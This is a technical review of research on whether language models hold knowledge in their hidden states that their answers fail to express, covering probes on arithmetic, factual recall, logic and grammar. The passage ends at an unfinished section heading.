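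The example is a single exchange, and the graph omits part of Claude's computation, which could in principle include a carrying step. The example also does not show that models can never describe their own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) lists descriptions of arithmetic among the things models get wrong, but models also gave some accurate reports in its experiments, which insert a concept into a model's hidden states and then ask the model about it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether further training can make such descriptions match what happens inside the model.

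As with pronunciation, models learn number patterns that text seldom states, and these patterns can affect their output. But the chatbots that rhymed *cough* with *tough* or *rough* answered incorrectly, whereas Claude got only the description wrong. A closer parallel to the rhyme errors would be a model that gives a wrong sum even though its hidden states contain the right one.

### Right results behind wrong answers

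In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) looked for such cases in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Gemma got only 3,329 of about 320,000 three-digit sums wrong, and all but one of those answers had the wrong hundreds digit. The researchers assembled 800 sums, about half of which Gemma had got wrong, and trained probes on the hidden state at the equals sign to predict the first digit of the correct sum. In the last layers, the best probes were right on more than 90% of sums not used in training.

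They do not give a separate score for the sums Gemma got wrong, but these make up half the set, so we can estimate a minimum. A probe that copied Gemma's answers would score 50%. To reach 90% overall, a probe would have to find the correct digit in at least 80% of Gemma's errors, even if it got every sum right that Gemma did.

One of the successful probes multiplies the hidden state by two learned vectors, uses the results as coordinates on a plane, and computes the digit from the angle, with ten digits to a full turn. A probe based on digits arranged along a straight line failed, which suggests that Gemma too arranges them in a circle.

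Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes could be doing the addition themselves. They trained probes on layer 5 to read the digits of the two numbers being added, and these were 88% to 100% accurate. Yet probes on the early layers could not predict the sum, which a probe able to add should have managed. This is a useful control, but the later layers may hold a rough sum that a probe can learn to correct. Sun and colleagues prefer this reading, in which the probes refine "partial, noisy information" about the result. They also do not compare the probes with Gemma's output probabilities. The right digit may often have had the second-highest probability, in which case the information was not hidden in the strict sense used by Gekhman and colleagues.

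The gap is wider when models compare numbers. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models were right 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Linear probes on their hidden states were right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. Even if every probe error fell on a question the model also missed, the probes would have correctly answered at least 86% of the questions each model missed.

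But the probes had an advantage, since they were trained on this exact task and the models saw only one example in the prompt. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, apparently imitating the example. When Yuchi and colleagues trained the models on the task too, their average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 91.6%, close to the probes' 96.4%. Much of the gap was therefore due to the models' unfamiliarity with the task format. Adding the probe's errors to the training objective raised the average to 94.8%, although Llama 3.1 got slightly worse. Yuchi and colleagues did not change any hidden state while a model was answering, so they cannot say whether the models use the comparison that the probes found.

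*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examined two much larger models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as they processed meaningless filler tokens before answering. In five of seven combinations of model and task, a decoder recovered intermediate results about as often when the model's answer was wrong as when it was right, with differences of at most ten percentage points. In those five combinations, the errors probably arose after the model had worked out the intermediate result.

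### Attempts at correction

Detecting an error has not usually been enough to fix it. Sun and colleagues used a probe to flag suspicious steps in Gemma's written solutions to word problems. It flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. They then told Gemma that the flagged step looked suspicious and had it redo the sum. With the best wording, Gemma corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all the right ones unchanged. The prompt did not include the digit that a probe could have supplied, and Gemma could still copy the wrong result from the text.

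Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, report far more success. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve word problems step by step, then copied one hidden state at a time from the written solution into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. For more than 99% of problems, at least one copy produced the right answer. These included nearly all the problems the models had got wrong when solving them step by step.

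That figure is easy to misread because it counts a problem as solved if any of the possible copies works. In Llama, a solution of 100 tokens allows 1,600 different copies, and the researchers need to know the right answer to tell which one worked. When they replaced the successful hidden states with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still led to the right answer. The contents of the hidden states evidently matter in most cases, but a search through enough random vectors might also solve many problems.

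The copies may also have worked by making the model reason again. Copying states from verbs and names succeeded more often than copying states from the numbers in a calculation, and it tended to make the model write out a new solution. In Llama, copies from the first quarter of a solution worked 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for copies from the last quarter. If the copies contained a finished result, the later ones should have worked better. Mehrafarin and colleagues show that the hidden states can help a model reach the right answer, but not that the states already contain it.

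Researchers can correct an error more directly when they can find the step that went wrong. Models often have to compute a result without writing it down. For (4 + 5) × 3, Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude that push towards writing 9 but also feed the calculation of 27 when the context shows that a multiplication is still to come. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) gives one example, chosen to illustrate its method, of a model getting the order wrong. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. Suppressing a single multiplication feature made it add first and reach the correct answer, 147.

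Other interventions show that a decodable answer may have little effect on the output. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), swapping whole hidden states during written reasoning often changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. An earlier attempt to steer the model along a probe's direction was inconclusive because it changed none of 400 answers, even in a check designed to confirm that the steering worked.

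*Beyond the Readout* (2026) gives one reason why a number can be easy to decode but have little immediate effect. It splits a hidden state into a part that controls the next token and a part that encodes the numerical answer. Replacing the first part with one from another sum made the model write that sum's first digit with 94.7% probability, compared with 14.0% when the second part was replaced. On this account, the second part mainly affects later digits. This could explain why some decodable results seem unused, but it doesn't explain the errors in Gemma, where the probes recovered the correct value of the digit that the model was about to get wrong.

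## Facts that models recognise but fail to produce

Gekhman and colleagues compared probes with the model's output probabilities on factual questions, such as which company makes a certain bus. These questions have many plausible wrong answers, so researchers can test how well a model ranks a whole list of candidates. Sun and colleagues did not compare their arithmetic probes with output probabilities.

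### Ranking the candidates

Let *S*(*q*, *a*) be any score, computed from the model, that should be higher when *a* is a correct answer to question *q*. Gekhman and colleagues pair every correct answer with every wrong one and count how many pairs the score puts in the right order:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A tie counts as a failure. The full definition averages K over all wordings of a question, but the experiment used only one wording. A second measure, K∗, is 1 if the ranking is perfect (K = 1) and 0 otherwise. For example, if the only correct answer ranks below one of 200 wrong answers and above the rest, K is 199/200 but K∗ is 0.

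External scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. Internal scores can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if, for some internal score,

average K of the internal score > highest average K of any external score + Δ

where Δ is a margin large enough to rule out chance differences.

Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores. The first is the probability that the model writes the answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The second adjusts this for length by taking the *n*th root for an answer of *n* tokens. The third is the probability that the model labels a proposed answer correct when prompted with the question and that answer. Their internal score came from a linear probe trained to separate correct answers from wrong ones using the hidden state after the question and answer.

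One question put to Gemma 2 9B was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. With two correct and four wrong candidate answers, there are eight ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Adjusted for length | Judged correct | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
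| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, the correct answer *Volvo* beats three wrong answers, but *Volvo Buses*, which is also correct, comes last. Adjusting for length moves the wrong answer *BMW Group* above *Volvo*, so one more pair is in the wrong order. When Gemma judges the answers, *Volvo Buses* beats three wrong ones and ties with *BMW Group*, and *Volvo* beats two. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

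The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but it gives even *Volvo Buses* less than a 50% chance of being correct, and *Volvo* scores only 0.015 higher than *BMW Group*. K depends only on the order of the scores, so a tiny difference counts as much as a large one.

### A thousand attempts at each question

The main experiment used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B). Each answered about 1,700 questions asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model, and also collected the answer it gives when it always picks the most probable token. Another language model checked every answer against the true one from the Wikidata database. For 64% of questions, the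 samples did not include the true answer as Wikidata words it, so the researchers added it by hand.

The probe had a higher average K than every external score for all three models and all four topics. The gap between the probe and the best external score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These percentages are relative, so a K of 0.7 against 0.5 is a gap of 40%. The best external score was always the one based on the model's judgement. The models were therefore better at checking answers than at writing them, and this was the main reason for Llama's small gap.

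For 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Yet for 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it. The figure falls to 7.2% if the count includes only questions where no sample was correct in any wording and the model's probability of writing the true answer was below 1%. This stricter count excludes the Volvo question because Gemma sampled *Volvo*, though never *Volvo Buses*.

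Taking more samples would be a slow way to obtain these answers. An answer with a probability of 1% has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), so answers that never appeared probably have probabilities well below 1%. Luck cannot explain the probe's success. The published counts for the spouse questions imply more than 200 different candidates per question, so a random ranking would put the true answer first less than 0.5% of the time.

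However, the definition requires the internal score to beat every external score, and the researchers tested only three. They trained the probe on labelled answers to 2,000 other questions but did not train any of the external scores. An external score trained on the same answers might have done better. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that output scores already contain most of what earlier studies called hidden knowledge.

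### Whether the added answers favour the probe

The answers added by hand came from a database, while all the wrong candidates came from the model. A probe that could tell the two sources apart might rank the database's answer first without any information about the fact.

The probe may have learned from its training to prefer tidy names like those in Wikidata. Gekhman and colleagues trained it only on questions where the model's most probable answer matched Wikidata's wording, so every correct answer in the training set had Wikidata's style. They sampled the wrong answers at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more common and can produce odd text.

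The training also created a bias in the other direction. The correct answers were those the model was most likely to write, and the wrong answers were generally less likely. A probe that had learned to prefer likely answers would rank an answer low if the model never wrote it.

The size of the effect also limits how much the database's style can explain. Under the stricter count, the probe ranked the true answer first for about one in eight questions where every sample was wrong (7.2% out of 56%). A probe that mainly detected style would probably have succeeded much more often. Style could still account for some of these cases.

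The probe's success in picking answers depended heavily on the true answers added by hand. When Gekhman and colleagues had it choose among only the answers each model had written, it was right for 23.7% of questions on average, compared with 22.3% for choosing the answer the model was most likely to write. Adding the missing true answers raised the probe's figure to 32.0%. For Gemma, which had the largest gap in K, the probe's advantage without added answers was only half a percentage point. This doesn't contradict the gap in K, because picking the single best answer is a different task from ranking pairs.

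A direct check would be to add a wrong name from the database that the model had never sampled, and see how often the probe ranks it first. Gekhman and colleagues report neither this check nor a comparison with a classifier that sees only the text of the answers. In other work, Villuri and colleagues found that ten features of the visible answer could match or beat probes on hidden states when models wrote their own answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times. In one of its tests, a probe picked a correct answer from four candidates for 27 of 32 questions. A selector that saw only surface features was right on 24, and random choice would average 20.7.

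### Testing storage by behaviour

Researchers cannot train a probe on models such as GPT-5, whose hidden states are not public. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines stored knowledge by what a model can write, which made it possible to test closed models too. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. Gekhman and two of the other authors also worked on the hidden-knowledge study.

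One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. The questions about it are:

- **Completion:** The model reads the article up to "along with bassist" and continues it.
- **Question in context:** The model reads the same passage, followed by a question asking for the bassist's name.
- **Direct questions:** Without the passage, the model has to name the bassist who formed Love and Money with the three musicians. There are two wordings.
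- **Reverse questions:** The model has to name the band that Paterson formed with them, again in two wordings.
- **Multiple choice:** The four direct and reverse questions appear again with four options each.

Each model answered every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. For a question *q*, the grade is

*g*(*q*) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model encodes a fact if *g* is above 0.5 for at least one of the two tests that include the passage. It knows the fact if *g* is above 0.5 for all four direct and reverse questions without options. Calderon and colleagues tested encoding only without thinking, and knowledge both with and without thinking.

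| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Neither encoded nor known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% |
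| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% |

The second column is the sum of the next three, apart from rounding. In these models, at most 1% of facts fell outside the categories shown because a model failed the encoding tests but could recall the fact with thinking.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall roughly 25–33% of them without thinking. Calderon and colleagues conclude that retrieval now limits the factual accuracy of the best models more than storage does. The Gemma 3 results suggest that recall improves with model size, although Calderon and colleagues say it does not necessarily do so. The 1-billion-parameter model directly recalled about 6% of the facts it encoded, and the 27-billion-parameter model recalled about 47%. Recall failures were still more common overall in the larger model because it encoded many more facts.

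In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not know directly, and less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Their correct answers also became more consistent over the eight attempts, so Calderon and colleagues rule out greater variety in the answers, which would make at least one more likely to be right, as the main reason for the recovery. Gemma 3 has no such training and had to be prompted to reason step by step. This raised its chance of getting at least one answer right but made it less reliable from one attempt to the next.

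The two remaining explanations are that thinking might help a model retrieve a stored fact, or might let it work the fact out from other things it has learned. Calderon and colleagues favour retrieval because a question about a band's bassist needs no chain of deductions and because the gains were concentrated among encoded facts. They acknowledge that this concentration is also compatible with inference. A model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to work it out.

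### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures were more common for obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but it directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Thinking raised recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

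Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that models store rare facts but have trouble retrieving them. But the small difference in encoding is partly due to the test. Both groups are close to 100%, which leaves little room for a difference, and a model can pass the test on two facts while storing one much less firmly than the other.

They also could not check whether the closed models had read the articles. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using OLMo 2, a family of open models with public training data. Their rare facts were about people and things whose names appeared exactly once in that data. Internal measurements separated rare facts with a score of 84%, but the models expressed only 54% of them in their answers. The gap was narrower in larger models. The two percentages come from different tests, so the 30-point difference is not the share of facts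 that the models stored but failed to express. The difference does suggest that the difficulty with rare facts is not limited to WikiProfile.

Reverse questions were harder too, a weakness known as the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reverse ones. Thinking reduced this gap from 9 points to 2. With multiple choice, the reverse questions were easier than the direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four.

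The multiple-choice results show that models can recognise answers that they fail to produce. Calderon and colleagues also infer that models have learned the link between the two names in both directions and fail only when they have to produce the answer. The results don't show this, because a model could pass a reversed multiple-choice question using a link in one direction. If *Love and Money* is among the options, the model can start from the band and retrieve its bassist, just as in a direct question. It may also be able to rule out wrong options, such as Friends Again in their example, which the question mentions as the musicians' former band.

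### One success against four

The definitions of "encoded" and "known" make a gap between them likely. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to encode a fact, but all four to know it. Suppose a model passed each test 80% of the time, independently of the others. It would encode 96% of facts (1 − 0.2²) but know only 41% (0.8⁴), even though the tests were equally hard. In practice, a model that passes one test of a fact is more likely to pass another, so the true effect is smaller.

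Under the strict definition, which requires passing all four questions without thinking, GPT-5 did not know roughly 35% of the facts it encoded. It failed on about 17% when only the direct questions counted, so much of the 35% comes from requiring the model to answer in both directions. The remaining 17% is still a substantial share of facts that GPT-5 could express with the passage but not in reply to an ordinary question.

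Calderon and colleagues defend the asymmetry by arguing that one success is enough to show that a fact is stored, while robust knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. The first claim holds only if the model cannot work out the answer from the passage. They took several precautions against this:

- The passage stops before the answer, so the model cannot copy it.
- The researchers excluded facts that a reader could easily guess. Their checks kept 12,031 of 33,709 candidate facts before they reduced the set further.
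- Models took the encoding tests without thinking, which prevents them from writing out a deduction.
- The main results held when the researchers raised the threshold for *g* from 0.5 to as much as 0.99. With eight attempts, that means every gradable answer has to be correct.

The first two are the most useful. Gemma 3 1B also got little help from the same passages, encoding only 14.3% of the facts, so the passages do not simply reveal the answers. But a stronger model may be better at inferring an answer from the same clues. Turning off thinking does not prevent this, because models can carry out some steps within a forward pass, as Claude does when it adds 36 and 59. Raising the threshold does not prevent it either, because a model that can infer an answer may do so on every attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested, also judged which facts were too easy to guess, and it may have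 missed clues that other models could use.

Calderon and colleagues checked the effect of wording by comparing success rates for the two versions of each question. None of 104 comparisons showed a significant difference, which suggests that neither version was harder overall. But a model could still fail on different facts in each version. Requiring success on both would then lower the number of facts counted as known, even if the two success rates were equal.

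They also checked whether focusing on encoded facts could explain why models did worse on reverse questions. The encoding tests ask for the same name as the direct questions, so selecting encoded facts could favour direct questions. They still found reverse questions harder when they included all facts and when they compared answers of the same type, such as people or places.

None of these checks measures how often a model could infer the answer. Researchers could measure this by giving a model similar passages about events that happened after its training ended. The model could succeed only by inferring or guessing, so its success rate would show how much to subtract from the 95–98%.

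### What counts as hidden

Calderon and colleagues suggest that models may be able to express, in the right context, some of the facts that earlier studies found only with probes. If so, a model that fails to state a fact when asked one question might state it in response to another prompt.

Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge counts any score based on token probabilities as external, whatever the prompt. One of their own scores uses a prompt that asks the model to judge an answer instead of writing one. If another prompt made the output scores rank answers as well as the probe does, the knowledge would no longer count as hidden. One prompt is enough to show that a fact is accessible, but no study can try every prompt, so a finding of hidden knowledge is always provisional.

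But a helpful prompt may contain part of the answer. A passage that describes the Volvo B58 as a bus would remove the confusion with BMW's engine, and Gemma could then copy *Volvo* from the product's name. That correct answer would not show that Gemma had stored the manufacturer. Gekhman and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the model only a question and a proposed answer, though their probe may have learned other clues from its training examples.

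If a model transcribes *cough* and *tough* correctly but says they rhyme, its error is closer to a failure of recall than of encoding, in Calderon and colleagues' terms.

A looser measure of knowledge uses only the model's output. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* reports that correct answers are often among a model's most probable candidates even when its response is wrong or expresses uncertainty, and proposes counting these answers as retained knowledge. A measure of this kind could count *Volvo*, the second most probable of the six answers, as something Gemma knows, without using a probe.

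The two main studies also tested different models, so the high encoding rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 may not apply to the models in which Gekhman and colleagues found hidden knowledge. The models closest in size to those that Calderon and colleagues tested were Gemma 3 4B and 12B, which encoded 43% and 64% of the WikiProfile facts.

Researchers could compare the two approaches directly by taking the 7.2% of questions on which 1,000 samples failed and the probe succeeded, and giving the models a relevant passage with the answer removed. If the models then wrote the true answer more often than they do when given passages about unfamiliar facts, the right context would have elicited facts that had seemed available only to a probe. If they still failed, that would strengthen the case that some facts are hard to reach from any ordinary prompt, provided the probe's success did not come from the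 style of the added answers.

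## How much is lost in the last step from scores to words

Comparing a probe only with the words a model writes does not show whether information was lost inside the model or in the last step, when scores become a word. Villuri and colleagues distinguished the two using yes-or-no questions about logic, and found that most of what their probe could read was still present in the output logits.

### A model that always says yes

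They worded each of 30 patterns of logical proof for 20 subject areas, which gave 600 arguments. For each argument, they gave a model the premises and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion follows, once with the valid conclusion and once with an altered one. The altered conclusion differed by a single change in meaning, usually an added or removed negation.

Qwen3-0.6B, an Alibaba model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES all 1,200 times and so scored 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states labelled 89.8% of the conclusions correctly. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 of the 30 proof patterns, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every pattern, so it could not succeed by memorising the patterns.

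They also used AUC to measure how well different scores rank the conclusions. AUC is the share of all pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion in which the valid one scores higher, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC resembles Gekhman and colleagues' K, but it pools all the questions, whereas K compares only answers to the same question. The probe's AUC was 0.96.

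The other score needs no training and no access to hidden states:

margin = logit of YES − logit of NO

A model that has to choose between the two words outputs YES whenever the margin is above zero. In Qwen3-0.6B, the margin had an AUC of 0.89, so the model's output scores ranked the conclusions well even though its answers were all the same. Six invented conclusions show how this can happen.

| Conclusion | Valid | Margin | Answer if the threshold is 0 | Answer if the threshold is 3 |
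| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | 5.0 | YES | YES |
| B | Yes | 4.2 | YES | YES |
| C | No | 3.4 | YES | YES |
| D | Yes | 3.1 | YES | YES |
| E | No | 2.0 | YES | NO |
| F | No | 1.5 | YES | NO |

Of the nine pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, only C and D are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. With the threshold at zero, three of the six answers are right. Moving it to 3 makes five right without changing any score. Ravulapalli and Chadha's invented model, which always answers "rhyme" although its scores separate rhymes from non-rhymes, also has a badly placed threshold. In Qwen3-0.6B, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and none of the 1,200 margins was negative.

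### Moving the threshold

Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold on 29 proof patterns and applied it to the remaining one. This raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. The fitted threshold was about 2.93, so the answer was read as NO unless the model gave YES about 19 times the probability of NO.

Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well. This requires no labelled examples, but it does require a batch of questions and the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid, and someone asking a single question has neither. Estimating the offset from prompts with placeholder text brought accuracy to only 55.9%. A threshold fitted to one wording of the question gave between 63% and 83% accuracy on other wordings.

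Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to about 82%. The average margin fell from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero. The AUC hardly changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after), which suggests that the examples did little to teach the model how to check a proof. They did change the order of some conclusions, since the correlation between the rankings before and after was 0.79.

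The same pattern held across five models and 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order. The further the average margin was from zero, the lower the accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Part of this correlation is inevitable, because a model whose margins all lie on one side of zero must score 50% on a balanced test. But rewording the question also changed the ranking much less than it changed the accuracy, which was not inevitable.

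The version of Qwen3-0.6B without the later training to please users also answered YES nearly every time, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so the offset does not come from that training.

Larger models in the same family had a better threshold and left less for the probe to add.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct when writing freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
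| Correct when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Correct with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 (computed before rounding). On the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong, a probe was still right 63.4% of the time.

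The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the smaller one when writing freely because it wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 responses, a problem unrelated to the threshold. It was right in 93.7% of the others. A researcher who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that the larger model was worse at logic.

Changing the threshold cannot correct every error in the output scores. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, such as B for a conclusion that follows and A for one that does not, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one arrangement. The model separated the two kinds of conclusion almost perfectly but ranked them backwards, apparently because it gave the letters the wrong meanings.

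### Three diagnoses

When a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the margin with a probe can help locate the problem. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases.

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What could recover the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad threshold | High | High | A new threshold |
| Information that the output direction misses | About 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden states |
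| Information absent | Low | Low | Neither of these |

The output direction is the difference between the stored vectors for YES and NO. In Qwen3-0.6B, this direction separated valid from invalid conclusions about 75% as well as the probe's direction did, so the small model had a slightly wrong direction as well as a very bad threshold. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the two directions separated them equally well. A diagnosis of "absent" is provisional, because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

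In *Learning to Read Out*, about 0.4% of the way through Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe could distinguish singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's output favored the correct verb form only at chance (50%). Either a missed direction or a constant preference for singular verbs could explain this result, because the output test counted how often the correct verb had the higher score, which fixes the threshold at zero. Computing the AUC of the difference between the two verbs' scores would show which explanation applies.

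A probe can partly answer the logic questions without the premises, perhaps because a conclusion with an added "not" may sound odd on its own. Given only the conclusion, a probe reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when it also had the premises. When the invalid conclusion only swapped who did what to whom, the AUC was 0.592 with the conclusion alone and 0.915 with the full input. The hidden states therefore contain the result of checking the premises, but much of the 0.962 reflects how plausible the conclusion sounds, and the same may be true of the margin.

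To remove that clue, Villuri and colleagues built a maze task. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model has to answer whether the ant ends at a given position. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone doesn't show whether the answer is yes or no. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

Qwen3-0.6B again always answered YES. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. This result is a useful control because it shows that the method does not always find a hidden answer. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

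The short paths fit the paper's main claim less well than the logic questions do. The margin's AUC exceeded the chance level of 0.5 by less than half as much as the probe's did. The larger Qwen3-1.7B fits the claim better, with a margin AUC of 0.799 and an accuracy that rose from 52.5% to 70.9% after correction. How much of the information reaches the output scores evidently depends on the task and on how well the model can do it.

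### Asking a model about language

Researchers who test grammar can also use either a model's scores or its replies. To find out whether a model has learned that plural subjects take plural verbs, they can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of *are* and *is*, or they can quote the phrase and ask which word should come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave better results. The two methods also agreed less when the question was further from plain next-word prediction.

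Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong reply to such a question does not prove that a model lacks the rule. They suggest calling the information in a model's sentence probabilities its competence and its replies to questions its performance. (Liao and Shi instead use "competence" for what probes find.)

A bad threshold could explain part of the difference. When Hu and Levy asked about one sentence at a time, they counted a reply as correct if "Yes" scored higher than "No" for a good sentence, or lower for a bad one. A model that leans towards "Yes" loses points under this rule. Comparing the probabilities of two sentences requires no threshold, so this bias doesn't affect the result.

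*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) used a scoring rule that cancels a model's general lean toward "Yes" or "No". An item counts as correct if the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" is higher for the good sentence than for the bad one. Yes-or-no questions still gave the weakest results of the methods tested, so a better threshold would not solve all their problems.

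The test concerned emphasis. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", a speaker would stress *senator* in "Phil gave a book to the senator", not *book*. Pasternak wrote 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is emphasized with capitals, italics and similar means. All 17 models, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, gave the better sentence a higher probability more often than chance. Small models did worse when asked to choose between the two sentences, but the larger models in Google's Gemma 4 family did much better, and the best of them chose correctly 95.3% of the time.

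Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely add emphasis unprompted, which distorts the probability of writing an emphasised sentence but matters less when the model only has to read one. To test this, Pasternak marked the emphasis with random strings of symbols instead. Accuracy fell under both methods, but more under the one that uses sentence probabilities, as expected if the explanation is correct.

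Reading the probabilities is therefore not always the better test. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) found a similar reversal in 21 open models. Those with fewer than 70 billion parameters judged grammar better by their sentence probabilities, while the larger ones did better when asked directly. Both methods were accurate, but they often disagreed on individual items, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

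Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's replies report on its own probabilities. If so, the replies should predict that model's probabilities better than those of a near-twin, such as the same model trained from a different random start. The replies showed no such advantage. This null result cannot rule out self-knowledge, but it suggests that a model answers grammar questions using partly different information from what it uses to write. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly counts a report as introspection only if it depends on internal states beyond what the input alone provides.

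A model has different logits for every prompt, so information can affect the scores under one prompt and not under another. This matters for the claim that hidden knowledge is already in the logits. Kim and Lee (2026) give an example involving sound in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* They trained a linear classifier on token embeddings to tell words that start with a vowel sound from those that start with a consonant sound, using only words whose spelling and sound agree. The classifier then sorted exceptions such as *hour* and *university* almost perfectly in three small models, and got all 41 right in Llama-3.2-3B.

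Kim and Lee created embeddings for invented words and varied them only along the classifier's direction. The models' preference moved from *a* to *an*, so they use this information when they write. The change did not have the same effect on their answers to explicit questions about sound. If the information does not affect the margin for those answers, moving the threshold would not help. The models could be answering from spelling or from some other representation of sound.

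Probes can also detect grammatical differences that sentence probabilities obscure. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell ordinary English sentences from scrambled ones, then tested them on standard collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The probes separated the two groups better than sentence probability did. A sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are and how plausible its meaning is, so a correct but unusual sentence can score below an ungrammatical one.

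In Wang and colleagues' Dutch results, Gemma 2 9B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 86% of closely matched pairs, but the AUC was only 0.63 when they pooled all the sentences. A threshold could separate the two sentences in most pairs, but its position varied from pair to pair, so no single threshold could separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones well.

### Answers with more than two options

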